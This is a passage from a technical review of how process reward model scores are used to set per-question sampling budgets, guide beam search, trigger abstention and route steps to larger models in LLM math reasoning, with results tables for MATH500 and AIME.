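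Their version of the rule also accounts for uncertainty about $p$ by averaging the chance of at least one correct answer over the predicted distribution. If $p$ is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, the average $p$ is 0.5 and the simple rule gives 7 samples. Averaging the chance of success over the two cases gives 38, because 7 samples are often too few when $p$ is 0.1.

The 25-point difference for Llama-3.2-1B is far too large to be noise, since accuracy measured on 500 questions has a standard error of about two points. Using the refitted budget instead of all 64 samples lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 2.2 points. Losses this small are harder to distinguish from noise for any one policy, but accuracy fell for all six.

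Park's tables don't include a fixed budget of the same average size, such as 15 samples for every question with Qwen-2.5-7B, so they don't show how much of the benefit comes from adapting to each question and how much from drawing more than one sample. In Ma's results, Qwen-2.5-7B and R1-Qwen-7B came close to their best MATH500 accuracy with an average of about six samples, so a small fixed budget might do well too. But the refitted scores do track difficulty. Park and colleagues report that the easiest of MATH500's five levels got about a quarter as many samples as the hardest.

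### AIME

On AIME, the refitted budgets were between 91 and 100 per cent of the maximum, so adapting them saved few samples. R1-Qwen-7B scored 0.180 with 96 per cent of the samples, against 0.267 with all 64. Qwen-2.5-7B scored higher with the smaller budget, reaching 0.189 with 91 per cent of the samples and 0.117 with all 64.

These gaps amount to about five and four questions out of 60, and such small changes in budget are unlikely to explain either gap. The comparison is also noisy. Llama-3.2-1B drew all 64 samples under both methods, yet got one question right with the adaptive budget and none with the fixed one.

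The team ran 100 trials per question for the adaptive method. Llama-3.2-1B's average over those trials is exactly one question in 60, which suggests that they reused one stored set of solutions. If so, the trials don't measure how much the result would change with newly generated solutions.

The rule also draws the most samples for the questions that the policy is least likely to solve. Llama-3.2-1B generated 3,840 solutions for one correct answer. With a maximum of 64 samples, the 99 per cent target cannot be met when $p$ is below about 0.07. Park and colleagues call their choice optimistic and note that a system could instead say "I don't know" or use a more capable model.

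### When more samples don't help

The other two PRMs gave less extreme scores to bare questions. On MATH500, the original scores produced averages of 5.5 samples with Math-Shepherd and 4.9 with ReasonEval. The table gives accuracies and, for the refitted budgets, the average number of samples in brackets.

| Policy | Math-Shepherd, 64 samples | Original, 5.5 samples | Refitted | ReasonEval, 64 samples | Original, 4.9 samples | Refitted |
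|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.380 | 0.321 | 0.363 (41) | 0.290 | 0.289 | 0.310 (30) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.562 | 0.542 | 0.545 (16) | 0.478 | 0.506 | 0.501 (16) |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.774 | 0.752 | 0.741 (8) | 0.734 | 0.740 | 0.729 (8) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.846 | 0.844 | 0.835 (7) | 0.750 | 0.813 | 0.795 (10) |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.764 | 0.749 | 0.777 (20) | 0.530 | 0.634 | 0.614 (13) |
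| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.848 | 0.814 | 0.821 (16) | 0.628 | 0.719 | 0.702 (11) |

With Math-Shepherd, refitting clearly helped Llama-3.2-1B, the weakest policy. For Llama-3.1-8B, it nearly tripled the number of samples and added only 0.3 points. For the two Qwen2.5 policies, the original scores gave slightly better accuracy with fewer samples.

With ReasonEval, the original scores did better for five of the six policies. Three policies were less accurate with all 64 samples than with a single attempt, because ReasonEval often picked a wrong answer over a correct one. The results were even worse on AIME, where R1-Qwen-7B was right 14 per cent of the time on a single attempt but on none of the 60 questions when ReasonEval chose among 64 samples.

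The rule assumes that the system always recognises a correct answer. Suppose $p$ is 0.10 and the PRM accepts every correct solution and a tenth of the wrong ones. A set of 44 samples has a 99 per cent chance of including a correct answer, but by Agrawal and colleagues' formula the system returns a correct one only about 53 per cent of the time. A calibrated estimate of $p$ doesn't fix this. When a PRM ranks as badly as ReasonEval did here, an inflated score can help by keeping the number of samples small.

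### Beam search

Park and colleagues also adapted beam search. One version changes how many next steps it tries from each prefix, and the other changes how many prefixes it keeps. In the first version, if the lowest estimate among the eight prefixes is 0.10, the rule requires 44 continuations in total, so the search tries six from each.

On MATH500, with the Qwen PRM, both versions came within about two points of the full search's accuracy for the four ordinary policies, using 53 to 99 per cent of the budget. For the R1 models, they beat the full search with much less of the budget. R1-Llama-8B scored 70 per cent with the full search, and 83 and 85 per cent with the two versions, which used 36 and 40 per cent of the budget. This may be because the PRM scores these models' unfinished reasoning inaccurately, so a smaller search has fewer chances to discard good solutions.

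Every beam search used a refitted PRM, so the experiment doesn't show what effect the original scores would have had. Each result also comes from a single run, and to save time the team applied the search only at every fifth step. The runs with Math-Shepherd and ReasonEval used just 100 MATH problems and 30 AIME problems.

### Stopping when one solution is far enough ahead

Another way to save samples is to generate solutions in batches and stop once one has a clear lead. Li and colleagues did this with a maximum of 16 solutions. When no solution was far enough ahead, the system went back to a doubtful step in one of them and continued from there. They report lower accuracy when the system used only an ordinary PRM's scores than when it also used BetaPRM's estimate of its own reliability (21.4 per cent compared with 26.0 per cent on MathVision).

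But that comparison also changes the PRM. Stopping on the scores alone was at least as accurate as ordinary best-of-16 with a standard PRM in seven of eight tests, and used 36 to 57 per cent fewer tokens. This rule compares solutions with each other, so if every score is too high by the same amount, the error cancels. However, neither these tests nor the team's others involved an unfamiliar policy.

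### Declining to answer

Deciding whether to answer requires an absolute estimate of $p$, the probability that the answer is correct. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which studies short factual questions, uses a scoring rule with a threshold $\tau$. A correct answer earns $1-\tau$, a wrong one loses $\tau$, and "I don't know" earns 0. The expected score for answering is $p - \tau$, so answering is better than abstaining only when $p > \tau$.

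If $\tau = 0.5$ and $p$ is the original Qwen PRM score, Llama-3.2-1B would answer at least 75 per cent of the AIME questions and lose almost 0.5 points per answer, because it is nearly always wrong. These figures follow from Park's sampling budgets, not from a test in which the model could decline to answer.

*Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule throughout a solution. The system stops as soon as the policy's success probability falls below the value of the alternative, such as asking a human expert. The paper proves that this is never worse on average than always finishing, but the proof requires the true success probability of that particular policy. If the true probability is 0.10, the PRM's score is 0.95 and the alternative is worth 0.40, the system continues and loses 0.30 on average compared with stopping.

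One study trained a small network on the policy's own internal activations to predict whether its answer would be correct, instead of using an off-the-shelf PRM. The system was tested on OlympiadBench, a set of very hard problems, and declined 90 per cent of the questions. With the language model Phi-3, it was right on 64 per cent of the rest, against 34 per cent for the best alternative method. With Qwen2.5, the figures were 91 and 75 per cent. These comparisons fix the share of questions declined, so they test how well the estimates rank the questions. Inflated estimates that gave the same ranking would do equally well if the developer raised the threshold to match.

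### Handing over to a stronger model

In *Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2025), a small language model writes each step and a PRM scores it. If the score is below 0.7, a larger model rewrites the step. The small model then attempts the next one.

This worked fairly well without recalibration. Across six benchmarks, a pair of Qwen2.5-Math models with 7 and 72 billion parameters averaged 72.7 per cent, against 71.8 for the larger model alone. A pair of Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters averaged 41.9, against 41.4. The same threshold also worked with four different PRMs for a smaller Qwen pair. In one of the eight main settings, the pair averaged 59.4, slightly below the larger model's 59.9, but choosing a separate threshold for each benchmark raised the pair's average to 62.1.

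A threshold can work here because a low score often indicates a bad step, and rewriting that step may be enough to fix the solution. The small model's own success probability matters less because the model doesn't have to finish the solution alone.

Even a perfectly calibrated score for the small model can lead to the wrong question being sent to the large model. Suppose the small model succeeds on one question with probability 0.30 and the large model with probability 0.35, and on a second question the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.95. If questions scoring below 0.5 go to the large model, it gets the first question, for a gain of 0.05, but not the second, where the gain would have been 0.35.

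Maheswaran, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) measured this waste in *Arbitrage*. When the larger model rewrote 70 per cent of the steps, more than half of its rewrites (about 40 per cent of all steps) did not raise the PRM score. They trained a small router model to predict whether the larger model's step would score higher, and used the larger model only when it probably would. With Llama models of 1 and 8 billion parameters, accuracy under the fixed threshold stayed close to the 1-billion model's over a wide range of settings, while accuracy with the router rose quickly towards the 8-billion model's. On OlympiadBench, this pair reached the same accuracy up to 1.97 times as fast with the router.

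The router's predictions correlated only weakly with the actual difference in scores (rank correlation about 0.15), but they still improved on the fixed threshold. The team compared the two methods when each kept the same share of the small model's steps, so inflation that preserved the order of the scores would not have affected the result. Refitting the PRM to the small model with an order-preserving curve therefore wouldn't have closed the gap. The router did better because it estimated how much the larger model would help, but developers have to train it separately for each pair of models.
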